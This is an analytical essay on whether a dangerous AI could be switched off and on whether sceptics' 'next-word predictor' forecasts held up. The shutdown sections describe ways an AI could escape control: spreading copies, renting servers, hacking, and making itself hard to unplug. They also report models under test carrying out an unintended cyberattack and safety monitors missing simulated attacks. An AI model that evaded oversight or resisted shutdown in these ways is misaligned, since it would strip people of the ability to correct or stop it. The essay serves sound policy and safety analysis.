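Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, answers the switch-off claim with a counter-parody. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) he describes modern computer viruses as malevolent AIs of very low capability, and says that this makes it obvious why turning an AI off may not be practical. In a 2025 podcast interview he called the claim silly and challenged people to turn off a computer virus, or the Bitcoin network. His reply amounts to this:

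1. People can always turn off software that misbehaves.
2. A computer virus is software that misbehaves.
3. So people can always turn off a computer virus.

The parody uses Trump's word "always", so its premise is a universal claim that a single virus people couldn't switch off would refute. Swoboda and colleagues' version makes no such claim about software in general. To weaken a qualified claim, such as that people can usually stop a dangerous program in time, Yampolskiy needs evidence from the overall record of malicious software.

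He also overstated his case in the interview by saying that nobody can turn off a distributed system. Police did turn off one of the programs described below.

### Four outbreaks

The history of malicious software (malware) is public and well documented, although nobody can count infections exactly.

| Outbreak | Estimated infections | Time until people contained it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
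| Morris worm, 1988 | 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | A few days | University programmers analysed it and circulated fixes |
| Conficker, 2008 | 9 to 15 million at its peak | Months to cut off its authors; nobody ever removed it completely | A coalition blocked the domain names it used |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000, in about 150 countries | About seven hours for the first wave | A researcher registered a domain name |
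| Emotet, 2014 | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | More than six years | Police in eight countries took over its servers |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they slowed to a halt. Teams at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analysed it overnight and had fixes within about a day. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they couldn't receive the emails explaining the fixes. The figure of 6,000 infected machines is little more than a guess extrapolated from one campus.

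Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, because millions of people had not installed the fix. Infected machines looked for new instructions at 250 domain names a day, which the program generated from the date. Security companies, researchers and domain registries formed a coalition to block those names in advance. Conficker's creators then increased the number to 50,000 a day, and the coalition persuaded registries in about a hundred countries to block those as well. The creators eventually gave up. These efforts made Conficker mostly harmless but never turned it off. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

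WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that it contacted a domain name that nobody owned, and he registered the name for about eleven dollars to track the infections. The program shut itself down whenever that domain answered, so Hutchins had stopped the outbreak by accident. By then hospitals in England had begun cancelling appointments, eventually about 19,000, and stopping the spread did not unlock any files. Versions without the shutdown check circulated later, and one interrupted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2018.

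Emotet began as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. In January 2021 police took over its servers and used them to send infected machines an update that deleted the program that April. People did turn off this distributed system, contrary to Yampolskiy's statement in the interview, although its operators had rebuilt it by November.

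The record refutes the claim that switching off software is always easy. It also includes successes, and nobody had to shut down the internet in any of the four cases. But the successes depended on favourable conditions. Conficker, WannaCry and Emotet all relied on particular domain names or servers that defenders could take over, and with WannaCry the defenders were also lucky. We can't estimate from these four cases how often people succeed, because they are famous for being unusually bad, and antivirus programs stop a great deal of malware that hardly anyone hears about.

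The Bitcoin network has run almost without interruption since January 2009. In 2021 China, which then had roughly half of the world's Bitcoin miners, banned mining. The network's computing power fell by about half within two months but had recovered by around the end of the year, largely because miners moved their machines to other countries. However, Bitcoin pays the people who run it, and no broad coalition of governments has tried to end it. Its survival is good evidence that people will keep a system running when they profit from it, but much weaker evidence that a determined worldwide effort could not stop such a system.

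### How AI differs from malware

The best objection to the parody is that malware is tiny and could hide on any of billions of devices, while a large AI model needs expensive servers whose owners have reason to notice if something else is using them. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long. DeepSeek-R1, a language model published in 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly two billion times as much as Slammer. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 15 hours, and a home computer could not run it at a useful speed.

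This difference matters, but it has limits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second between two data centres could transfer the same file in nine minutes. A single server with eight of the right chips can run the model, and companies have bought such chips by the million. An AI could also rent servers under a false name if it had money. Scarce hardware makes it hard for a frontier model to spread like a worm, but it would not prevent a few dozen copies from running at badly secured companies. As methods improve, a given level of ability tends to need less hardware.

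Other differences make AI harder to stop. WannaCry could not change its own code after Hutchins registered the domain, but a capable AI might notice a countermeasure and respond to it. Conficker gives some idea of what this would be like, because its creators responded to the coalition by increasing the number of domain names 200-fold. The defenders kept up, but they faced a small group of people who could tire, lose interest or go to prison.

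Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would counter attempts to stop it so well that every checkpoint after its creation would fail. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks and store backup copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They infer this largely from Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A critic can accept the inference and still expect people to encounter much weaker systems first. Those systems would make mistakes, and people could learn from switching them off. How reassuring this is depends on how much warning people get from the weaker systems.

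Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and new models often have abilities that their developers did not predict. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The mood had changed by September 2026. As Hall reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but a slowdown is much harder to carry out than to support.

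### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered by listing six properties that can make any system hard to unplug. The table pairs each property with an example from outside AI.

| Property | Example | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
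| Rapid gains in power | Slammer reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | AI that improves AI could advance faster than institutions decide |
| Gains or aims that people can't see | Emotet arrived in emails that looked like replies from colleagues | Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from its parameters |
| Robustness | Hospitals have generators in case the power fails | Engineers design online services to survive the loss of any one machine |
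| Dependence | Economies still burn fossil fuels despite the damage | Businesses and individuals come to rely on AI |
| Defence | A nuclear arsenal deters attack | An AI might use hacking, propaganda or weapons |
| Expansion | Conficker copied itself from machine to machine | People or the AI itself can copy its files |

Sourbut separates these properties from the question of whether an AI would have a motive to resist shutdown. A system can be hard to unplug even if it has no aim of staying on. For example, a government may rescue a failing bank because too many other businesses depend on it, whatever the bank's managers want. Enough of any one of the six properties can be sufficient to make a system hard to unplug.

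He expects dependence to cause trouble first, both economic dependence and emotional dependence on AI friends and partners. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, similarly suggests that AI could become as hard to do without as the internet. Devoted users might resist a shutdown, and if some countries granted AIs rights, people might come to see switching one off as murder.

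Malware is a poor model for dependence on AI, because hardly anyone wants a virus to keep running. The difference favours the risk proponents, who could have used coal as a better parody. If people can simply switch off whatever turns out to be dangerous, they should have been able to stop using coal soon after they learned what it does to the climate. But dependence at least develops visibly, so a hospital or bank that uses AI can keep a fallback and practise working without it, much as it prepares for a power cut.

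### When an AI has already spread

The claim that a dangerous AI can simply be switched off is hardest to defend when the AI already has copies around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He asks what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice.

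One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take roughly 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid that people need collapses. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

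Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, since payments, public safety and much of industry depend on it. It would also be difficult, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. The United States has the most influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But this system exists for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete it, without the internet to help them coordinate.

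Vermeer also considers programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down and remove it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing this situation is therefore paramount.

These findings are weaker evidence against the critics than they may appear, because Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and assumes that the AI has already passed nearly every checkpoint. He told Hall that a global shutdown would be "almost impossible" but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The switch-off claim is therefore strongest before an AI has spread. Vermeer's emphasis on prevention also resembles Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous system,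 although Pinker uses that advice to argue that people can relax, while Vermeer wants them to prepare.

Even a government with good options would have to work out what was happening before choosing one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that simulated a meeting of the president's national security team during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to diagnose what the attack meant for the country and then recommend a response.

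### Noticing in time

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not intended the attack. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so nobody responded to the warning signs for at least that long. People did stop the attack, and later that month OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

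Schmidt answered the extinction question by saying that people would notice and would then turn the computers off. The incident supports the second claim much better than the first. Test results from Anthropic also suggest that noticing is the less reliable step. According to Axios, the company ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The test concerned Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and real misbehaviour might be cruder than attacks designed to be difficult. Even so, the results give little support to the assumption that people would certainly notice.

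People who notice that an AI is dangerous may still hesitate to switch it off. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the decision to NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings about the cold. Switching the AI off is certain to hurt people the decision-maker knows, such as customers and shareholders. The benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened, so nobody can prove afterwards that the decision was right. Each delay therefore seems reasonable, until someone has to decide in a hurry.

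The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. A reader objected that the board failed because it never gave the public a good reason, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a good reason. The objection is fair, but it implies that switching off an AI depends on persuading people, and the evidence may be ambiguous when the AI has only begun to misbehave.

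Switching off a model may also be difficult in practice, because it may run in many data centres and at more than one company. In 2016, Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had taught it to post offensive messages. A week later, somebody accidentally switched it on again.

Making shutdown the default is a sensible remedy for some of these problems. OpenAI's new procedure does this in part. When its monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a signal every minute and stop working when the signal does not arrive. Under either arrangement, the AI stops if people can't decide what to do. Neither helps if the monitor misses the problem, or if the AI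 is running on chips without the feature.

### The debate over mandatory kill switches

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend.

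The bill's supporters agree with its critics that a working switch is possible, but they don't think one will be there when people need it unless the law requires it. In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches.

The sharpest complaint about the bill is that it gives the government too much power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects that officials could shut down AI technology "on a whim". Vice President JD Vance had a different suspicion, telling reporters that AI companies begging the government to regulate them felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse" (AP, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*, 2026). Vermeer's worry is almost the opposite of Charles's. He thinks shutting a system down is so costly that the people in charge might never use a switch, even where one is trivial to build.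 Both worries are reasonable, because somebody has to judge which unintended actions are risky enough to justify a shutdown, and that person could be too eager or too reluctant.

Other specialists doubt that "switch" is the right word. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a company needs a set of measures for stopping, isolating and safely degrading a system, and policies, set in advance, for when to use them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the metaphor reductive because so many technologies are interconnected. Some of these measures are already sold commercially. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work, so an operator can stop one agent or every agent in a company account.

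The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for decisive action, while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted the White House to take the lead. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members take their seats.

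A law of this kind would make the switch-off claim more accurate for models that run on their developer's servers, which at present include most of the strongest ones. It would help much less with a model that someone has stolen or whose developer has published its parameters, because the developer no longer controls every copy. The comparison with Conficker is much closer for these models.

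## "It only predicts the next word": how the forecasts turned out

Some critics see no need to argue about power or off switches, because they doubt that language models will ever be capable enough to be dangerous. They say a language model only predicts the next word. This is a fair description of next-token prediction, the main stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call this process autoregressive.

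People draw two conclusions from this description. The capability claim is that a next-word predictor will never do certain things, such as arithmetic or planning. The understanding claim is that it doesn't understand anything it does. If a model adds correctly, the capability claim is wrong about arithmetic, but someone can still hold that the model adds without understanding numbers. The capability claim matters more for AI risk, since an AI that seized a power station would control it whether or not it understood electricity.

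Training a model to predict the next word sets no obvious limit on its ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 AGI Friday newsletter, gives the hypothetical example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes this down. A model would be better at predicting the fever from the cough if it had worked out something about the disease. Predicting a text can therefore take more knowledge than writing it. The example shows only that training would reward such knowledge, whereas the sceptics' forecasts were about whether models would acquire it.

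### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made both claims. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains only the expressions.

They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus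 can't help.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument on some definitions of meaning. If meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside it, a system that only ever deals with language has no access to meaning. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of a particular flaw in current models that better engineering might fix. Under that definition, nothing a model does could count against the argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the argument on different grounds, claiming that the statistics of text alone can capture some of the connection between words and the world.

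Readers disagree about whether the octopus story also makes a forecast. *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the story to mean that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. The text supports Guerzhoy, because Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". That claim is hard to refute, since anyone can say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough. But Bender and Koller also described particular tasks and tried two of them on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

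| Task | What Bender and Koller reported or expected | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | GPT-2 gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers in 2020. |
| Advise someone with sticks and a bear | GPT-2 suggested punching the bear and running to the store. | Current chatbots give sensible advice, but they have had more than text prediction in their training. |
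| Run a program after training only on Java code | Impossible | Models trained on code and other text can often predict what short programs will do. |
| Answer questions about a photo after training on text and unconnected photos | Impossible | Developers succeeded by training models on images paired with text, which the test rules out. |

The arithmetic forecast failed almost immediately. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, more than a month before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers correctly every time when the prompt included some solved examples. It got about 80% of three-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of five-digit sums, so it had not mastered addition, but it could easily add three and five.

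The result for programs is less clear. In *CRUXEval*, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. Code Llama 34B, a text predictor specialised in code, got a little under half right. However, its training data included far more than bare programs. Bender and Koller had already conceded that the Java code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these might learn some of Java's meaning. Their thought experiment may be correct about text with every trace of the world removed, but developers do not train models on such text.

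Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus could not keep up a meaningful conversation without learning meaning, because people constantly say new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a text predictor can only memorise. After training on 992 sums, the small network in Belrose and Pope's example could add numbers it had never seen, so the assumption is false at least for arithmetic.

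The understanding claim is much harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without paired translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. AGI Friday considers the distinction purely philosophical once a model answers as well as a person who understands. That goes slightly too far, because someone who understands a problem can usually solve small variations of it, and researchers can test whether a model can too.

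### A table, an apple and a stubborn man

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known of these forecasts while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of an object on a table. Anyone can see that pushing the table will move the object too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this. He said that a machine trained on text, however powerful, was "never going to learn about this", even if it was a "GPT 5000".

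Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 reasoned easily about such physical situations a year later. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of the forecast because it could also process images and OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback. The interview also put the answer into text that later models could learn from, but the example is so ordinary that this probably made little difference. Fridman gave a better explanation in a 2024 conversation with LeCun (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that people would make fun of him if he knocked over a cup, and that someone who read enough jokes of this kind could work out that cups fall and break.

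LeCun was not persuaded. He estimated that a large model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. The comparison counts every repeated view of the same wall, so it does not measure how much someone could learn about tables from either source. His 2024 forecast was also narrower. He accepted that developers could train a language model to plan a trip from New York to Paris, but not to control each muscle movement needed to get up from a chair, because words cannot describe those movements in enough detail. This is more plausible than the forecast about the table, and it rules out much less of what a text predictor might do.

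In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Roberts and Watumull, argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that programs like ChatGPT had "ineradicable defects". They gave the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They printed ChatGPT's answers to questions about Mars but reported no test of this sentence. GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days later, interprets it correctly, though one correct answer does not refute a claim about what a program "might well" do. Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, and made the universal claim that big data alone cannot teach the correct explanations. Within a few months, Beguš, Dąbkowski and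 Rhodes (2023) showed in *Large Linguistic Models* that GPT-4 could produce valid syntactic analyses, though it made mistakes.

They also claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as humanly possible ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it, for example with the words shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. *Anything Goes?* (Yang et al., 2025) extended the test to 12 languages and found that the model could largely, but not perfectly, separate real languages from impossible ones. The claim of equal ease is therefore wrong, although a weaker version might survive.

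Chomsky and colleagues considered explanation the mark of true intelligence. We can describe or predict the fall of a dropped apple, but explaining it means adding that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Current models can easily do this. A critic can answer that they are repeating textbooks, and the apple example can't rule that out. A new mathematical proof is a better test because it shows that something must be true and nobody has written it down before.

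### Failures that were not forecasts, and forecasts that held

Many of the embarrassing examples in this debate were reports on existing models, not forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* revisits prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave to GPT-2, whose output paired growing up in Hamburg with speaking fluent English, and growing up in Mykonos with speaking fluent Creole. Seven months later Marcus and Davis (2020) published similar failures by GPT-3. In one, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to go to court in a clean bathing suit. These reports were accurate about the models tested, but they are evidence about future models only with the added premise that more data and larger networks will not help. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti added something like that premise. *Imitating Imitation* quotes their 2020 verdict that to see GPT-3 as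 the beginning of a general form of AI was "merely uninformed science fiction". That verdict looks rash now, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

Several sceptical forecasts have held. Chomsky and colleagues predicted that developers would continue to struggle to make chatbots both useful and acceptable, and developers still do. LeCun said that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual". They have become much more accurate, but they still confidently state falsehoods. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he also expected such models to have a shelf life of about five years. That period ends in 2028, and the forecast looks unlikely to come true while companies keep building their main products on these models.

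LeCun's emphasis on perception also has some recent support. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Because the questions came from known failures, the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. But the drop from about 97% to 86% is the sort of inconsistency people have in mind when they doubt that a model understands.

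### Do errors compound?

LeCun also had a mathematical argument. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then right with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and an answer of *n* tokens with this probability:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

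If *e* is 0.001 and the answer is 10,000 tokens long, the probability is about 0.00005, or one in 22,000. LeCun concludes on the slide that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still said this in September 2025. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), collects posts in which he argued that more training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He thinks solving it would require models that are no longer autoregressive.

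The formula assumes that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption. It matters because errors may cluster. An error rate of 0.001 per token means an average of ten errors per 10,000-token answer, but if one answer in ten contained a hundred errors and the others contained none, the average would be the same and 90% of the answers would be perfect. Early models did tend to continue from a mistake as if it were correct, but this adds errors only to answers that already contain one.

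The value of *e* is also easy to overestimate. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects that a text can differ from what people typically write without becoming false or incoherent. There are many ways to write a correct proof, so an unusual word does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

The most important assumption is that nobody repairs an error. Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself. The table shows how much self-correction would help at the same error rate and length.

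| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Without repair, the formula would also rule out long human proofs:

1. A long chain of steps is almost certain to fail if each step has a small, independent chance of going wrong.
2. Mathematicians make mistakes, perhaps one in every thousand steps.
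3. So mathematicians almost never produce a correct proof of 10,000 steps.

The conclusion was false long before anyone built a language model. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 that turned out to contain a serious gap. He repaired the gap the next year with Richard Taylor's help, and mathematicians accept the result.

LeCun can point to a relevant difference between people and language models. In the 2024 interview, he said that people plan what they are going to say, whereas a language model produces "one token after the other without planning the answer". People can also go back and cross things out. This was a fair description of many chatbots at the time. But once the argument relies on this difference, the formula no longer shows that autoregressive models must fail, because the outcome depends on whether they can find and repair mistakes. A model can do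 this without erasing anything, by writing that the last step was wrong, trying another, and giving its answer at the end.

LeCun's slides listed reasoning, planning, maths and the use of tools among the things autoregressive models are not good for. They also included a sample image-generator prompt for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. Less than three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets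 a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

If each of those lines had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody repaired anything, the whole proof would have about one chance in 24 million of being correct, according to the formula. The proof succeeded because Lean makes it possible to find mistakes. Suppose again that a proof takes 10,000 tokens, with an error rate of 0.001 per token. Checking only the finished proof would take about 22,000 attempts on average, or 220 million tokens. If Lean can check each block of 100 tokens separately, a block is right about 90% of the time, and the system can rewrite the blocks that fail. The whole proof then takes about 11,000 tokens. Real proofs are more complicated, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof, but the example shows why frequent checking prevents exponential decay.

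The proof does not show that Claude would have succeeded alone. Alpöge guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most work also has no equivalent of Lean to check it. The best models score roughly 97% on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. An AI agent with that accuracy on each of 20 steps would complete the whole task correctly only 54% of the time if its errors were independent and nobody checked its work. LeCun's formula is a useful warning in such cases.

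### Reinforcement learning and the critics' best reply

Critics can answer that the systems behind these successes do more than predict text. After training a model to predict the next token, developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. For example, the model might write many solutions to a problem and a program marks them. Training then makes the tokens in the successful solutions more probable. The resulting probabilities also favour whatever tends to lead to a correct answer, so they no longer estimate what a person would write next. Developers also give models search engines, calculators and programs such as Lean. If the forecasts were about pure text predictors, the success of these systems does not refute them.

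Bender and Koller's 2020 paper already contained the basis for this reply. It defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and says that its arguments do not apply to systems trained on data that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. The success of current chatbots therefore does not refute most of the paper's forecasts. But GPT-3 did refute the forecast that simple arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM", because it could do simple arithmetic and was trained without reinforcement learning.

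The reply works less well for LeCun. His forecast about the table concerned machines trained on text, which gives him a partial defence, but his slides recommended abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of a different method of planning. He also said that the solution to compounding errors was to stop generating text autoregressively. Developers instead kept the autoregressive models and added reinforcement learning. This is not the redesign he described, even if someone could call it the "major redesign" he asked for.

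There is good evidence that the extra training matters. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. Its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) says that the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that the model began to stop and re-examine its own steps. But Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that the original models did at least as well as the ones with reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts at a problem and only one had to be right. In those experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce occasionally. The capability claim may therefore be true only of what a pure text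 predictor does reliably.

This reply works only if current systems are not mere next-word predictors, so a critic who uses it can no longer dismiss those systems by saying they only predict the next word. It also offers little reassurance about risk, which depends on the systems companies actually build.

### How a failed forecast differs from a parody

These failed forecasts are not, strictly, cases of an argument that proves too much, though risk proponents often present them that way. A parody needs a conclusion that is already known to be false when the parody is made. Anyone could have pointed out in 2023 that LeCun's formula ruled out long human proofs, just as anyone can say that human brains are predictors too. But nobody could have refuted Bender and Koller's forecast about arithmetic in 2019, because no model had yet passed the test. A forecast can be wrong even if its author overlooked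 nothing known at the time.

A failed forecast has an advantage over a parody because it does not depend on a disputed parallel. The argument's own conclusion has turned out to be false, so the argument must contain a mistake. People can still dispute whether the forecast covered the system that succeeded, as they do about reinforcement learning. Like a parody, a failed forecast also does not identify the mistake or prove the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 refuted a claim about what text predictors could never do when it did sums, without showing that text predictors would soon do everything.

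Fridman combined the two methods in 2024. He told LeCun that everything he said made sense, but that the same reasoning three years earlier would not have predicted the success of language models. This is a real parody, because by 2024 both men knew about that success. LeCun replied that the models' success showed the power of learning from unlabelled data, which he had long advocated, and that people are fooled by the models' fluency. He also admitted that the improvement from making the models larger had been a surprise. The first part of his answer explains why the models succeeded, but not why their remaining limits should be more likely to hold than the ones they had already passed.

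Nobody has compiled a complete list of sceptical forecasts, and people tend to repeat the ones that look worst in hindsight, so we can't infer from these examples how often sceptics are wrong. Risk proponents have also made forecasts that turned out wrong. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), recalls that in 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. A critic who cites this against Yudkowsky's present arguments has to show that they rely on the reasoning behind the 2001 forecast, and anyone who cites the table against LeCun has to show the same kind of link to his present arguments.

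## Would the same argument show that people do not think?

Someone can say that a language model only predicts the next word and so doesn't think, however many tasks it masters. Improving the model can't refute this claim, so people who reject it often respond with a counter-parody, arguing that the same reasoning would show that humans don't think either.

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocks the claim as part of a religion he calls "Justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot, meaning a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. They conclude that an AI takeover is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. Aaronson objects that this confuses what AI will do with whether it truly thinks. When a reader told him that GPT only seems to interpret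 and learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation.

The joke works against people who use "just" to dismiss the risks, but someone who denies only that AI thinks can accept it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that "just" claims often fail to specify what capacity the models lack, and that objection applies to this person too.

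### Do current models only predict?

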